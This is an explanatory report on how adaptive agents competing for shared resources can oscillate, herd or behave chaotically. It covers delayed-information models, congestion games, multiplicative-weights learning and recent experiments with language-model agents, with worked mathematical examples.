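# Instability from the Combined Choices of Adaptive Agents

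## How sensible individual choices can add up to an unstable whole

People and computer programs often compete for something that gets worse as more of them use it, such as a road, a server or a bar with few seats. If each one adjusts its choice based on what happens, the group may settle into an even division. It may also swing from one option to the other, crowd onto a single option, or move unpredictably, even though every member picks what looks best for itself. Researchers in computer science, economics, physics and AI safety study when such groups settle and when they don't.

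In a simple example, 100 programs share two identical servers, A and B, and a server with n programs answers each of them in n milliseconds. Once a second, every program receives a report of the load a moment ago and moves to the server that was less busy. At the start, 60 programs are on A and 40 are on B. After the first report, the 60 on A move to B and the 40 on B stay, leaving A idle. The next report shows A empty, so all 100 move to A, and a second later they all move back. The average wait rises from 52 milliseconds at the start to 100 and stays there.

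The programs are *adaptive agents* because they change their choices in response to what they observe. Each choice is *locally rational*, meaning best for the chooser on the information it has. At a 60:40 split, for example, a program would cut its wait from 60 milliseconds to 41 if it alone left A. The programs affect one another through *resource contention*, which is competition for something that becomes less valuable to each user as more agents use it. A 50:50 split is an *equilibrium* because no program gains by switching alone, since its wait would rise from 50 milliseconds to 51.

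The group may never settle at its equilibrium. An equilibrium is *stable* if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. If the programs moved one at a time and each read the current load, a 60:40 split would become 59:41 and so on until it reached 50:50. When they all respond together to an old report, a 51:49 split is enough to set off a mass move to the less busy server. The size of the swing depends on how many respond at once. If half the programs on the busier server move after each report, the split ends up swinging between about 67:33 and 33:67. If a tenth of them move, it ends up swinging between about 53:47 and 47:53. Repeated swings between overusing and underusing an option are an *oscillation*. The *information delay* is the time between a state of the system and the moment agents act on news of it. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg put this delay at the centre of a mathematical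 model at the Xerox PARC laboratory in the late 1980s.

Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, simulated nearly this situation with 20 consumers and two equivalent resources. When consumers had current information, they stayed close to an even split. When the information was 100 time units old, they oscillated between the resources, and longer delays widened the swings until at times everyone used one resource while the other was idle. The harm depended on how crowding affected consumers. Where they queued, the average time to complete a task rose only from 160 to 167 units, though its spread doubled. Where crowding pushed latecomers into worse places, as in a cinema, average quality fell from 9.6 to 7.6.

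The rush to one server is a case of *herding*, in which many agents make the same choice at once because they copy one another or respond alike to the same signal. Dahlin (1998), in *Interpreting Stale Load Information*, describes the signal-driven kind, a "herd effect" in which everyone sends requests to the machine last reported as underused and so overloads it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) covers 13 experiments on copying among agents built on large language models. When popularity influenced which songs the agents were shown, songs with an early lead were more likely to be picked for assessment and then got better assessments. The agents were generally more prone to herding than a human benchmark, but the comparison is loose because the people had listened to songs and the agents had read lyrics. A herd can stay with a popular song because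 the song does not get worse as its audience grows, whereas contention for a limited resource such as a server drives the herd away again.

### Waste without instability

A group can also reach a stable outcome that is bad for its members. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give an example named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers can take a road whose delay is always 1, or a road whose delay equals the share of drivers on it. They all take the second road, since its delay never exceeds 1, and so they all have a delay of 1. An even split would lower the average to 3/4. The equilibrium is wasteful, but it is stable because if some drivers switch to the first road, the second becomes faster and they come back.

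In traffic routing, the *price of anarchy* is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) surveys research on this measure. It is 4/3 in Pigou's example, which is the highest it can be in any road network where delay rises in a straight line with traffic. This limit applies only to groups that reach equilibrium. The two servers also have straight-line delays, and their equilibrium wastes no time, but the stampeding programs don't reach it and wait twice as long as they need to.

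The overgrazed common is the same kind of case as Pigou's roads. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, considers a herdsman who may add an animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman gains nearly the whole value of the animal, about +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So each herdsman keeps adding animals, and Hardin expected this to ruin the pasture. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that commons can avoid collapse with monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions. But even a common that survives may carry too many animals year after year, with no oscillation and no gain to any herdsman from removing one.

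### The local improvement assumption

Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, trace both problems to an assumption that designers of multi-agent systems commonly make, which they call the *local improvement assumption*. It holds that if one or more agents perform better while all the others perform the same, the system will perform better too. A *social pathology* is a behaviour of the system in which agents interact so that local improvements fail to improve the whole.

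In their version of the commons, ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching among the agents' tasks uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 units for useful work, or 8 per agent. An eleventh agent joins because it gains from joining, and that single move harms the group by reducing total useful work to 78 units.

In *cycling*, by contrast, one agent's change of state makes a change attractive to another, whose change unsettles the first, and the agents go around a loop of states in which, as Jensen and Lesser put it, "no new equilibrium is reached". Their main example is an arms race, in which each country answers the other's new weapons and neither becomes more secure. The two servers show where the assumption fails. When one program leaves the busier server at 60:40, it shortens its own wait and also reduces the sum of all waits from 5,200 milliseconds to 5,162.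 When 60 programs make that same move together, the sum rises to 10,000. Each move would be an improvement if the other programs stayed where they were, but they move at the same time.

Jensen and Lesser describe two further pathologies. In *lock-in*, agents gain by conforming to a standard that may be worse than another or that reduces the group's diversity. In *blocking*, agents occupy roles that others would fill better. Jensen and Lesser saw no clean way to guarantee the assumption. Making every agent's results independent of the others' actions would guarantee it, but would also remove the benefits of putting agents together.

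### Groups of agents as dynamical systems

An analysis that looks only for equilibria will miss cycling, in which the system keeps changing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, therefore treat a group of agents as a non-linear *dynamical system*, meaning a set of equations, with some fixed parameters, that govern how a set of variables changes over time. ("Non-linear" means that effects need not be proportional to their causes.) They use the term *destabilising dynamics* for the risk that systems which adapt to one another will produce dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability. If the agents' strategies are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of the environment. If the agents learn, their strategies are variables too, and the learning algorithm and its settings, such as how fast it learns, govern how those strategies change. Hammond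 and colleagues call only agents that learn "adaptive". This report uses the word more broadly, to include the programs on the two servers, which are unstable even though they follow one unchanging rule.

Reid and colleagues define destabilising dynamics more narrowly, as many agents acting independently but in unison, and so disrupting the environment they share. The environment may also react to what the agents do. In their example, shopping agents all switch to whichever energy or insurance seller has just cut its price. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, which does the same.

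In dynamical systems terms, an equilibrium is a fixed point and the two-server stampede is a periodic loop, which is inefficient but easy to forecast. *Chaos* is irregular motion produced by fixed rules, in which tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the logistic map as a model case. This rule turns a number x between 0 and 1 into αx(1 − x), where α is a constant between 1 and 4. When α is 4, applying the rule eight times turns 0.300 into 0.45 and 0.301 into 0.72, with no randomness involved. If x were the share of agents on a server, an observer who had measured it to within a tenth of a percentage point could not usefully forecast it eight steps ahead.

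### Measuring instability

Studies often use four measures. The *variance* of the number of agents who choose an option measures the size of the fluctuations, or *volatility*. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in units of agents. *Imbalance* is the average distance of an option's share from one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The *switching share* is the fraction of agents who change their choice from one round to the next. The *overload rate* is the fraction of rounds in which demand exceeds capacity.

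No single one of these measures is enough, as an experiment with AI agents shows. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on the language model GPT-5.4 mini, choose repeatedly between two identical roads. With no public report, one group went from a random 21:29 split to 29:21 and then to 2:48, and kept swinging. Across such groups, imbalance was 0.48, the switching share was 0.99 and the average trip took 96 minutes, against 60 for an even split. Other groups received a message that named the less crowded road and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Their imbalance (0.47) and average trip (95 minutes) were almost the same, but their switching share was only 0.07 because nearly all the agents stayed on one crowded road. This was not an equilibrium either, since at 47:3 an agent on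 the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The variance of a road's load would be close to zero in such a frozen group, so it would not reveal the long trips.

Where a group does fluctuate, the variance has a simple formula, which Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use to explain why similar agents overload a shared resource. Let N agents each choose an option with probability p, and count each agent as 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The variance of one agent's choice is p(1 − p). The variance of total demand is the sum of those N variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different agents. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and if any two agents' choices have correlation r, each pair contributes r·p(1 − p). Adding up gives:

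Variance of demand = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)r·p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 100 and p = 0.6, average demand is 60. If the agents choose independently (r = 0), the variance is 24 and the standard deviation is 4.9. If r is only 0.1, the variance is 261.6 and the standard deviation is about 16. Suppose the option can serve 70 agents. Demand exceeds that capacity in about 1.5% of rounds when the agents choose independently, but in roughly a quarter of rounds when r is 0.1 and demand roughly follows a bell curve.

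A larger group does not solve this problem if the agents' choices are correlated. With 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is 49, about half a percent of the group, because individual variations cancel out. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about 1,550, or some 15% of the group. Agents become correlated when they read the same reports, follow the same rules or run on the same underlying model, which is why *diversity*, meaning differences among agents in their information, rules, timing or model, matters so much. In the two-server stampede, which is the extreme case, each program spends half its rounds on A, always together with all the others, so p is 0.5, r is 1 and the standard deviation is 50 programs out of 100.

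Setting r to 0 gives the *coin-flip benchmark*, the result if agents chose independently at random with probability p = C/N, which fills the capacity C on average. A group that does worse than this benchmark would do better to ignore its information. In the two-server example, each program tosses a fair coin. The standard deviation is then 5 programs and the average wait is 50.5 milliseconds, only half a millisecond above the best possible, even though the programs read no reports. For the 50 drivers of Ezaki and colleagues, the same calculation gives an average trip of 60.8 minutes.

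Agents can do better than the benchmark if their choices are slightly negatively correlated, so that one tends to stay away when another comes. At r = −1/(N − 1), the variance disappears. Self-interested agents would not necessarily choose the benchmark either. Mori and Johnson use the El Farol problem, in which people decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded. With three agents and room for one, the benchmark probability of 1/3 leads to overload in 25.9% of rounds. A probability of 1/2 maximises the expected number of agents who choose correctly, but leads to overload in 50% of rounds.

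Mori and Johnson also infer from the formula that correlation makes overload more likely, but this isn't always true in larger groups. With 100 agents and room for 20, independent agents who each come with probability 0.2 cause overload in about 44% of rounds, usually by only a few agents. Perfectly correlated agents with the same probability cause overload in only 20% of rounds, but all 100 arrive in those rounds, so the overload rate alone doesn't measure how severe the problem is.

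### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show that a given rule leads to equilibrium, cycles or chaos in every case that meets its assumptions. Applying the result to a real system also requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the faithful model assumption, that the model's variables and possibilities match those of the system, which a proof cannot establish. Researchers can use simulations to study rules too messy for proofs and to change one factor at a time, as Klein and colleagues did with delay. This shows that the factor is sufficient to cause oscillation among agents built that way, but not whether real agents resemble them.

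Controlled experiments use actual people or AI models as the agents and can show that a change in their circumstances caused a change in behaviour. However, the settings are small and artificial. Ezaki and colleagues used two identical roads and immediate feedback, and their prompts asked the AI agents to consider how others might react. Field observation covers systems with real stakes and scale, but causes are hard to separate. On 6 May 2010, for example, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid a surge of high-speed algorithmic trading. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded the algorithms had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

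## The computational ecology model and the effect of delayed information

Huberman and Hogg set out their model in "The Behavior of Computational Ecologies", a chapter of *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), edited by Huberman. Offices and laboratories were then joining their computers into large networks. In a magazine article also titled "The Ecology of Computation", Huberman explains why these networks posed a new kind of problem. On a standalone computer, a central scheduler with access to the state of the whole machine controls when each program runs. Programs on a network move among workstations, printers and servers without advance information about which are free, and the information they use to choose may be late or inconsistent.

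A *computational ecology*, or computational ecosystem, is a large distributed computer system in which programs choose resources independently, using delayed and imperfect information. Huberman compares these programs to the members of a biological community, which also act on what they can find out locally. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, extends the comparison to human societies and markets. Hogg adds that even programs built for one overall goal, whose interests don't conflict, can neglect a common good because their information is limited. Huberman and Hogg modelled the share of programs using each resource, much as an ecologist can model the size of a population without following each animal.

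### Building the model

In *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, Youssefmir and Huberman restate the model for two resources. Let f be the fraction of agents using resource 1, so that 1 − f use resource 2. Each resource has a *payoff*, a number that measures how well it serves a user. The payoff depends on how many agents use the resource, and is G₁(f) for resource 1 and G₂(1 − f) for resource 2. When agents compete for a resource, its payoff falls as use rises, but the model also allows a resource that improves with use.

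Agents do not see the payoffs exactly. Each one perceives the true payoff of each resource plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and picks the resource that looks better. If ρ is the probability that an agent picks resource 1, then

ρ(f) = ½ [1 + erf((G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f)) / 2σ)]

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and gives areas under a bell curve. When the payoffs are equal, ρ is ½. When σ is small, nearly every agent identifies the better resource, and when σ is very large, each agent is almost equally likely to choose either one.

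Agents reconsider at random moments, α times per unit of time on average, and not all together as the programs on the two servers did. In a short interval, the same small fraction of the agents on each resource reconsiders. Of those agents, a fraction f were using resource 1 and a fraction ρ use it afterwards, so f moves towards ρ at rate α. The last ingredient is the information delay τ. Agents who choose at time t respond to the division at time t − τ, which gives the central equation:

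df/dt = −α [f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

The first term uses the current f because agents leave the resource they are on now, while the second uses an earlier f because they choose where to go using outdated information. With no delay and no errors, the group settles where the payoffs are equal, which is an ordinary equilibrium. Errors shift this equilibrium towards an even split of agents between the resources.

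### When delay makes the resting point unstable

The group is at rest at a value f* for which ρ(f*) = f*. Let the slope of ρ there be −b. The number b measures how strongly agents respond to crowding: if the report shows one more percentage point of agents on resource 1, the probability of choosing it drops by b percentage points. Writing x for a small deviation from f*, the equation becomes

dx/dt = −α [x(t) + b·x(t − τ)]

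With no delay, x shrinks at rate α(1 + b), so a stronger response brings the group back into balance faster. A delay can make the same response push x in the wrong direction, because agents are still correcting an imbalance that no longer exists.

To find when this happens, suppose x changes as e^(λt). Substituting gives

λ + α + αb·e^(−λτ) = 0

The deviation dies out if every solution λ has a negative real part. As the delay grows from zero, stability can end only when some solution reaches λ = iω, which corresponds to an oscillation of constant amplitude and frequency ω. Substituting iω into the equation and equating magnitudes gives ω² + α² = α²b², so ω = α√(b² − 1). Equating real parts gives cos ωτ = −1/b.

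If b is less than 1, no such ω exists, so no delay can destabilise the group. If b is greater than 1, oscillation begins at the critical delay

τ = arccos(−1/b) / (α√(b² − 1))

Because α multiplies the delay, the effect of the delay depends on how old the information is relative to the time between an agent's decisions. If agents reconsider half as often, the critical delay doubles. The oscillation that appears at the critical delay has a period of two to four times that delay, which gives an observer a rough way to recognise delay as the cause.

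The 100 programs on two identical servers fit the model if they reconsider at random moments instead of all at once. If the payoff is minus the wait in milliseconds, the resting point is an even split and b is about 56/σ. Programs that misjudge each wait by 10 milliseconds (σ = 10) have b = 5.6, and they start to oscillate when their information is older than about a third of the average time between decisions. To avoid oscillation at every delay, σ would have to exceed 56 milliseconds, which is more than the 50-millisecond wait they are trying to judge.

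Delay does not affect stability when agents imitate each other. If agents prefer an option because others use it, the slope of ρ is positive. The equilibrium is then stable at every delay if the slope is below 1, and unstable even without delay if it is above 1. In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, Huberman and Glance studied a related model in which people decide whether to contribute to a common good. They found that delay did not affect the stability of groups whose members expected others to follow the majority, but it did destabilise groups whose members stopped contributing when many others already did.

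### A worked example

Youssefmir and Huberman use the payoffs G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f), with α = 1. Resource 2 gets worse as more agents use it. Resource 1 improves until about two thirds of the agents are on it and then gets worse, as a shared database might become more useful with more contributors until the queues grow too long. The payoffs are equal, at 6.25, when f is 0.75. With these particular payoff functions, any other split gives the agents a lower average payoff.

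The table gives the formulas' results for a small and a large perception error. Delays are in units of the average time between an agent's decisions.

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resting share on resource 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Strength of response, b | 3.41 | 0.70 |
| Delay at which oscillation begins | 0.57 | never |
| Average payoff at rest (best possible: 6.25) | 6.23 | 6.13 |

For σ = 0.25, the last step is to divide arccos(−1/3.41) = 1.868 by √(3.41² − 1) = 3.260, which gives 0.573. So agents who perceive the payoffs fairly accurately begin to oscillate when their information is slightly more than half a decision interval old. Agents with four times the error never oscillate, however long the delay, but they settle further from 0.75. The resulting loss is small here, about 2% of the average payoff. The boundary between agents who can oscillate and those who never do, b = 1,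 lies near σ = 0.75.

Errors help because they spread out the agents' response. When resource 1 becomes slightly worse, nearly all accurate agents notice and avoid it, while inaccurate agents shift only a little on average. This works only if the agents' errors are independent, as the model assumes, because shared errors do not cancel.

Delay does harm even before oscillation begins. Any finite group fluctuates a little around its resting point because individual choices are random, and the linear equation gives the size of these fluctuations once that randomness is added. With current information, the variance of the number of agents on resource 1 is

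N·f*(1 − f*) / (1 + b)

This variance is 1 + b times smaller than under the coin-flip benchmark with probability f*. For 100 agents with σ = 0.25, the standard deviation is 2.2 agents instead of 4.6. This advantage shrinks as the delay grows. When b is above 1, the two variances become equal at a delay of arccos(1/b) / (α√(b² − 1)), which is 0.39 in the example. At delays between 0.39 and 0.57, the group is stable in the technical sense but more volatile than if its members had ignored the information. With σ = 1, the variances become equal at a delay of 1.25, and the group's variance never exceeds the benchmark by more than 41%.

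### From oscillation to chaos

The stability calculation shows when small disturbances grow but not what they grow into. *The ecology of computation* (Huberman, 1989), a conference summary, lists three kinds of long-run behaviour: fixed points, oscillations and chaos.

Very long delays give a rough picture of how the last two differ. If the delay is much longer than the time between decisions, the group has time to settle at the value of ρ that the old information implies before different information arrives. The share in one period is then roughly ρ applied to the share one delay earlier, and the equation reduces to applying a fixed rule repeatedly, as in the logistic map.

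With the payoffs above and σ = 0.25, a share of 0.50 leads to 0.97, because resource 1 has a clearly higher payoff at an even split. Crowding then drives the share down to almost zero. At that point the two resources have about the same payoff, because resource 1 is worth little without users, so the agents split evenly and the three-step cycle repeats. With σ = 0.35 and a starting share of 0.375, the sequence runs 0.94, 0.03, 0.60, 0.84, 0.21, 0.89, 0.09, 0.74 and does not settle into any short cycle.

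This irregularity depends on the hump in resource 1's payoff. If both resources only got worse with use, ρ would fall steadily as f rises, so ρ applied twice would rise steadily. Repeating a steadily rising rule moves the share in one direction toward a limit, so the group could at most alternate between two values. In the long-delay limit, contention alone between two resources produces regular swings, and chaos requires something else, such as a resource that is unattractive both when empty and when full.

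Huberman and Glance's groups fit this pattern. Members with "opportunistic" expectations thought their example would influence others most when about half the group was contributing, so their tendency to contribute rose and then fell as the number of contributors grew. In a simulation with ten members and a delay of four decision intervals, the group switched between a state in which almost nobody contributed and one in which contributions varied chaotically. Huberman and Glance warn that an average over time is misleading in such a case, because observing the group briefly gives little idea of its longer history.

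The same approach works for more than two resources. If the resources are identical, every pattern of imbalance among them obeys the linear equation above with the same value of b, so the condition for oscillation does not change. Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004), in *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, extended the model to any number of resources, with factory machines in mind. They treat oscillation and chaos as a practical problem when the allocation of work changes, and propose smoothing the response to reduce it.

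### What the simulations confirmed

The equation describes averages, so Kephart, Hogg and Huberman (1989), in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems*, compared it with simulations of individual agents making random choices. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), they showed that the two agree. Youssefmir and Huberman cite the same work among studies in which contention with delays led to oscillations and chaos and drove the system far from its best state.

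Adjali, Fernández-Villacañas and Gell (1994), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Distributed Systems*, independently checked part of this. They calculated the exact probability of each division of agents for a group in a steady state, and their results fully agreed with the 1989 simulations. Their example used purely competitive payoffs, 7 − f₁ and 7 − 3f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of agents on the two resources. The ideal share on resource 1 is again 0.75, and a perception error of 0.125 moved the resting point to 0.724. Putting those numbers into the stability formula gives b = 7.6 and a critical delay of only 0.23, so a short delay can destabilize competition for resources even without an unusual payoff.

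This agreement is good evidence that the equation correctly describes the combined behavior of many agents who follow the model's rules, but not that real programs follow those rules. Huberman's group was also running a real system, Spawn, which used idle workstations on a network, but the agreement doesn't show whether such a system would oscillate.

### Poor states that last a long time

Besides oscillating, a group can miss a good outcome by staying in the wrong stable state when it has more than one. Ceccatto and Huberman (1989) studied this case in *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies*. It can arise when agents gain from doing what others do, but not when ρ only falls as f rises, because ρ then equals f at a single point.

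Huberman and Glance explain the method, which applies when there is no delay. It uses a function

Ω(f) = ∫₀^f [u − ρ(u)] du

whose low points are the stable states. In a group of n agents, the long-run probability of a state f is proportional to e^(−nΩ(f)), so the lowest point is by far the likeliest in a large group. A group that starts at a higher low point must cross a barrier to leave it. Small deviations lead back to where the group was, and only a rare run of errors by many agents at once can carry it over. The average wait is proportional to e^(nh/σ), where h is the height of the barrier and σ again measures how imperfect the agents' information is.

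The wait therefore grows exponentially with the size of the group. If h/σ stays fixed at 0.1, going from 50 agents to 100 multiplies the wait by about 150. The crossing is quick, since its duration grows only with the logarithm of n. An observer would see a long calm and then a sudden change, with no outside event to explain it.

In one simulation by Huberman and Glance, two groups of six people who all contributed to a common good merged into a group of twelve. Contribution went on for almost 4,000 time steps and then collapsed. When the chance that an action misfired rose from 7% to 9%, the collapse came after hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

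Ceccatto and Huberman's method counts the lowest point of Ω as the optimal state. The group will most probably end up in that state, but it need not be the best one for the members. In this example, the long-lived "nonoptimal" state was better for them. Errors aside, each member of the merged group gained 1.5 when all contributed and nothing when none did, so the errors that eventually ended the long-lived state did harm. When the long-lived state is worse for the members, the same errors help the group escape it.

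### How far the assumptions matter

The model gives every agent news of exactly the same age, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that the age of the news varies from decision to decision, with an exponential distribution of mean T: most news is fairly fresh and a little is very old. The condition for λ becomes

Tλ² + (1 + αT)λ + α(1 + b) = 0

All three coefficients are positive, so both solutions have negative real parts and the resting point is stable for any T and b. In the σ = 0.25 example, a fixed delay of 1 causes growing oscillations, but varied delays that average 1 or 10 do not. The average delay in a real system is therefore not enough to tell whether the system will oscillate. The instability comes from many agents acting on information from the same moment, as happens when they all read one published report. Hogg and Huberman later used differences in delay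 in a reward mechanism meant to control the oscillations.

A second assumption is that the population is very large. In small groups, random fluctuations cause behavior to depart from the equation's predictions. Huberman and Glance's ten agents, with a delay of one decision interval, swung widely but less regularly than predicted, and the match improved as groups grew. Adjali and colleagues developed corrections for finite groups that worked reasonably well in steady states, especially when perception errors were not too small. They caution that their method does not apply near the onset of instability, where a designer would most want it. Even in a large population, the equations for averages can be incomplete. Youssefmir and Huberman found that they missed bursts of instability among 5,000 agents under the reward mechanism.

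The agents in the basic model also never learn from the cycle they are in. With σ = 0.25 and a delay just above the critical one, the group completes a swing about every 1.9 decision intervals, and the agents make the same mistake on each swing. Real agents might learn to anticipate it. In *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents*, Kephart, Hogg and Huberman (1990) gave the model's agents two ways to estimate the current state from delayed information. "Technical analysts" extrapolated from the system's recent behaviour, and "system analysts" used a model of the other agents to work out what they would do. Good predictions improved the performance of the whole system, but the technical analysts failed to allow for the effect of their own behaviour. The system analysts did extremely well with very accurate information about the other agents, but could do very badly when it was slightly wrong.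 A hybrid that used the system's actual behaviour to correct its model of the other agents was more successful.

In the delay equation, extrapolation can make the system less stable. An agent can extend the trend in the last reported share over the whole delay, acting on f(t − τ) + τ·f′(t − τ), where f′ is the rate of change. This is often a better guess than the raw report for one agent among many who do not predict. If all of them do it, the critical delay in the σ = 0.25 example falls from 0.57 to 0.28. Each agent projects a trend that the others' reactions are about to reverse, so the group responds most strongly when it should hold back. Extending the trend by only 0.1 time units instead raises the critical delay slightly, to 0.63.

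## Theory of learning in congestion games

The agents in Huberman and Hogg's model follow a fixed rule and act on outdated information. There is a strong argument that agents would do better if they learned from every round and saw its costs immediately, because in a broad class of games self-interested improvement provably ends at an equilibrium.

In a *congestion game*, each agent picks one of several permitted bundles of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. The cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973, along with a single number that tracks every agent's incentives at once. Let c(j) be the cost of a resource to each user when j agents use it. Rosenthal's *potential* Φ adds up, for every resource, the costs from the first user to the last:

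Φ = sum over resources of [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)], where n is the number of agents on that resource

When one agent moves alone from a resource with n users to one with m users, Φ loses the term c(n), the agent's old cost, and gains the term c(m + 1), its new cost. Φ therefore changes by the same amount as the agent's cost.

With 60 programs on server A and 40 on server B, Φ is 1,830 + 820 = 2,650. The first program to move from A to B cuts its wait from 60 milliseconds to 41, and Φ also falls by 19. The next mover saves 17 milliseconds, the one after that 15, and the tenth saves 1. The split is then 50:50, Φ is 2,550, and no program can gain by moving. In every congestion game, each improving move lowers Φ, so the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement. Because there are only finitely many arrangements, the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium.

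This proof depends on the agents taking turns. If all 60 programs leave A together, Φ jumps to 5,050 instead of falling. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) gives the smallest possible case, in which two agents on the same road both switch to the other one and back forever, even though neither has out-of-date information.

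### Learning by multiplicative weights

Real learners don't have to jump to whatever was best last time. *Multiplicative weights* is a more gradual rule, common in machine learning and optimisation. An agent keeps a probability for each option. After each round it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)^cost, where the learning rate ε is between 0 and 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If ε is 0.1 and two equally likely roads have costs of 3 and 1, the probability of taking the first road falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

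The rule is popular because it limits *regret*, the difference between an agent's total loss and the loss it would have had by sticking to the best single option throughout. If the agent lowers ε suitably over time, its average regret per round goes to zero.

Palaiopanos and colleagues studied what happens when ε stays fixed. They proved that under the linear version of the rule, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, the expected value of Φ falls in every round until the agents stop changing. This holds in any congestion game, even if everyone updates at once and at different rates. Under the standard version, however, two agents choosing between two identical roads fell into a two-round cycle from almost every starting probability that they shared. When one road cost 40% more per user than the other, the motion could be chaotic. Both examples involve extremely fast learning.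 In the first, one extra unit of cost divides an option's weight by about 22,000.

The linear version behaves well only within a limit on the learning rate ε. The multiplier has to stay positive, so ε must be less than 1 divided by the worst possible cost, which rises with the number of agents. An agent therefore has to know in advance how bad congestion can get.

### Two roads and a large population

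Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, replaced the two agents with a population so large that no single driver matters. Total demand is N and a share x of it takes road 1. The roads cost αNx and βN(1 − x), where α and β measure how steeply each road's cost rises with traffic. All drivers use the standard rule with the same ε and the same starting probability, so x is also the probability that each driver takes road 1. Putting the costs into the rule gives the share in the next round:

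x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

where b = β/(α + β) and a = (α + β)N·ln(1/(1 − ε))

The number b is the equilibrium share, which also minimizes total cost, so the price of anarchy is 1. The number a measures how strongly the population reacts. For small ε, a is roughly the product of the learning rate, total demand and the steepness of the costs, so doubling demand affects stability as much as doubling the learning rate.

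The map is easier to follow through the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), from which each round subtracts a(x − b). Near equilibrium, a deviation d in the share raises the log odds by d/(b(1 − b)), and the next round takes away ad. Converting back to shares, the new deviation is

d′ = [1 − ab(1 − b)]·d

If ab(1 − b) is below 1, the share moves towards b from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last and the equilibrium is unstable. The equilibrium becomes unstable above a = 8 when b is ½, about 9.5 when b is 0.7 and about 22 when b is 0.9. In the two-server example, where each extra program adds a millisecond, 100 programs begin to swing when ε exceeds about 0.039, which means that each millisecond of waiting cuts an option's weight by more than about 4%. Acting in rounds has a similar effect to the delay in Huberman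 and Hogg's equation, since everyone responds to the same past moment.

The two-agent examples of Palaiopanos and colleagues follow the same map, but a and b are calculated differently when each agent is half of the traffic. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) gives a = (α + β)ln(1/(1 − ε)) and b = (2β − α)/(α + β) for that case. The example with identical roads then has a = 10 and b = ½, and the other has a = 24 and b = ¾, so both are beyond the limit.

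### Regular swings and chaos

If equal traffic causes equal delay on the two roads, b is ½ and the motion stays simple. Chotibut and colleagues proved that when a is above 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-round cycle between some share x and 1 − x. When a is 10, the share on road 1 alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5%. When a is 20, it alternates between 0.7% and 99.3%. Nearly everyone then changes road every round, as the AI drivers of Ezaki and colleagues did without a public report.

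If the roads differ, a large enough a makes the map chaotic. The proof uses a starting share x₀ for which x₃ < x₀ < x₁, where x₁ and x₃ are the shares one and three rounds later. Over three rounds the log odds fall by a(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − 3b), so x₃ is below x₀ whenever x₀ + x₁ + x₂ is more than 3b. For example, with b = 0.3 and x₀ = 0.2, road 1 is underused, so for large a nearly everyone moves to it and x₁ is close to 1. The sum is then above 0.9, so x₃ is below 0.2. The map therefore has a cycle of exactly three rounds. By a theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, a map with such a cycle has cycles of every length, and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. The argument needs a starting share between 3b − 1 and b, and none exists when the roads are equally costly, because both numbers are then ½.

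Li–Yorke chaos guarantees that some starting points lead to irregular motion, but not that most do. Above the chaotic threshold, most starting points can still lead to a stable cycle for some values of a, and Chotibut and colleagues saw such cycles appear and disappear as demand grew. For a = 15 and b = 0.7, the sequence starting at 0.20 continues 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.59.

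This result differs from that of the delay model, in which contention alone between two resources gave only regular swings when delays were very long, because these learners' new probability depends on their old one as well as on the latest costs. In the sequence above, a share of 0.96 is followed by 0.34, but a share of almost 1 is followed by 0.84, because drivers who are nearly certain to choose road 1 need more than one bad round to abandon it. So as the current share rises, the next one first falls and then rises again. The learning rule causes this bend, whereas in the delay model a similar bend came from a resource that was unattractive when empty.

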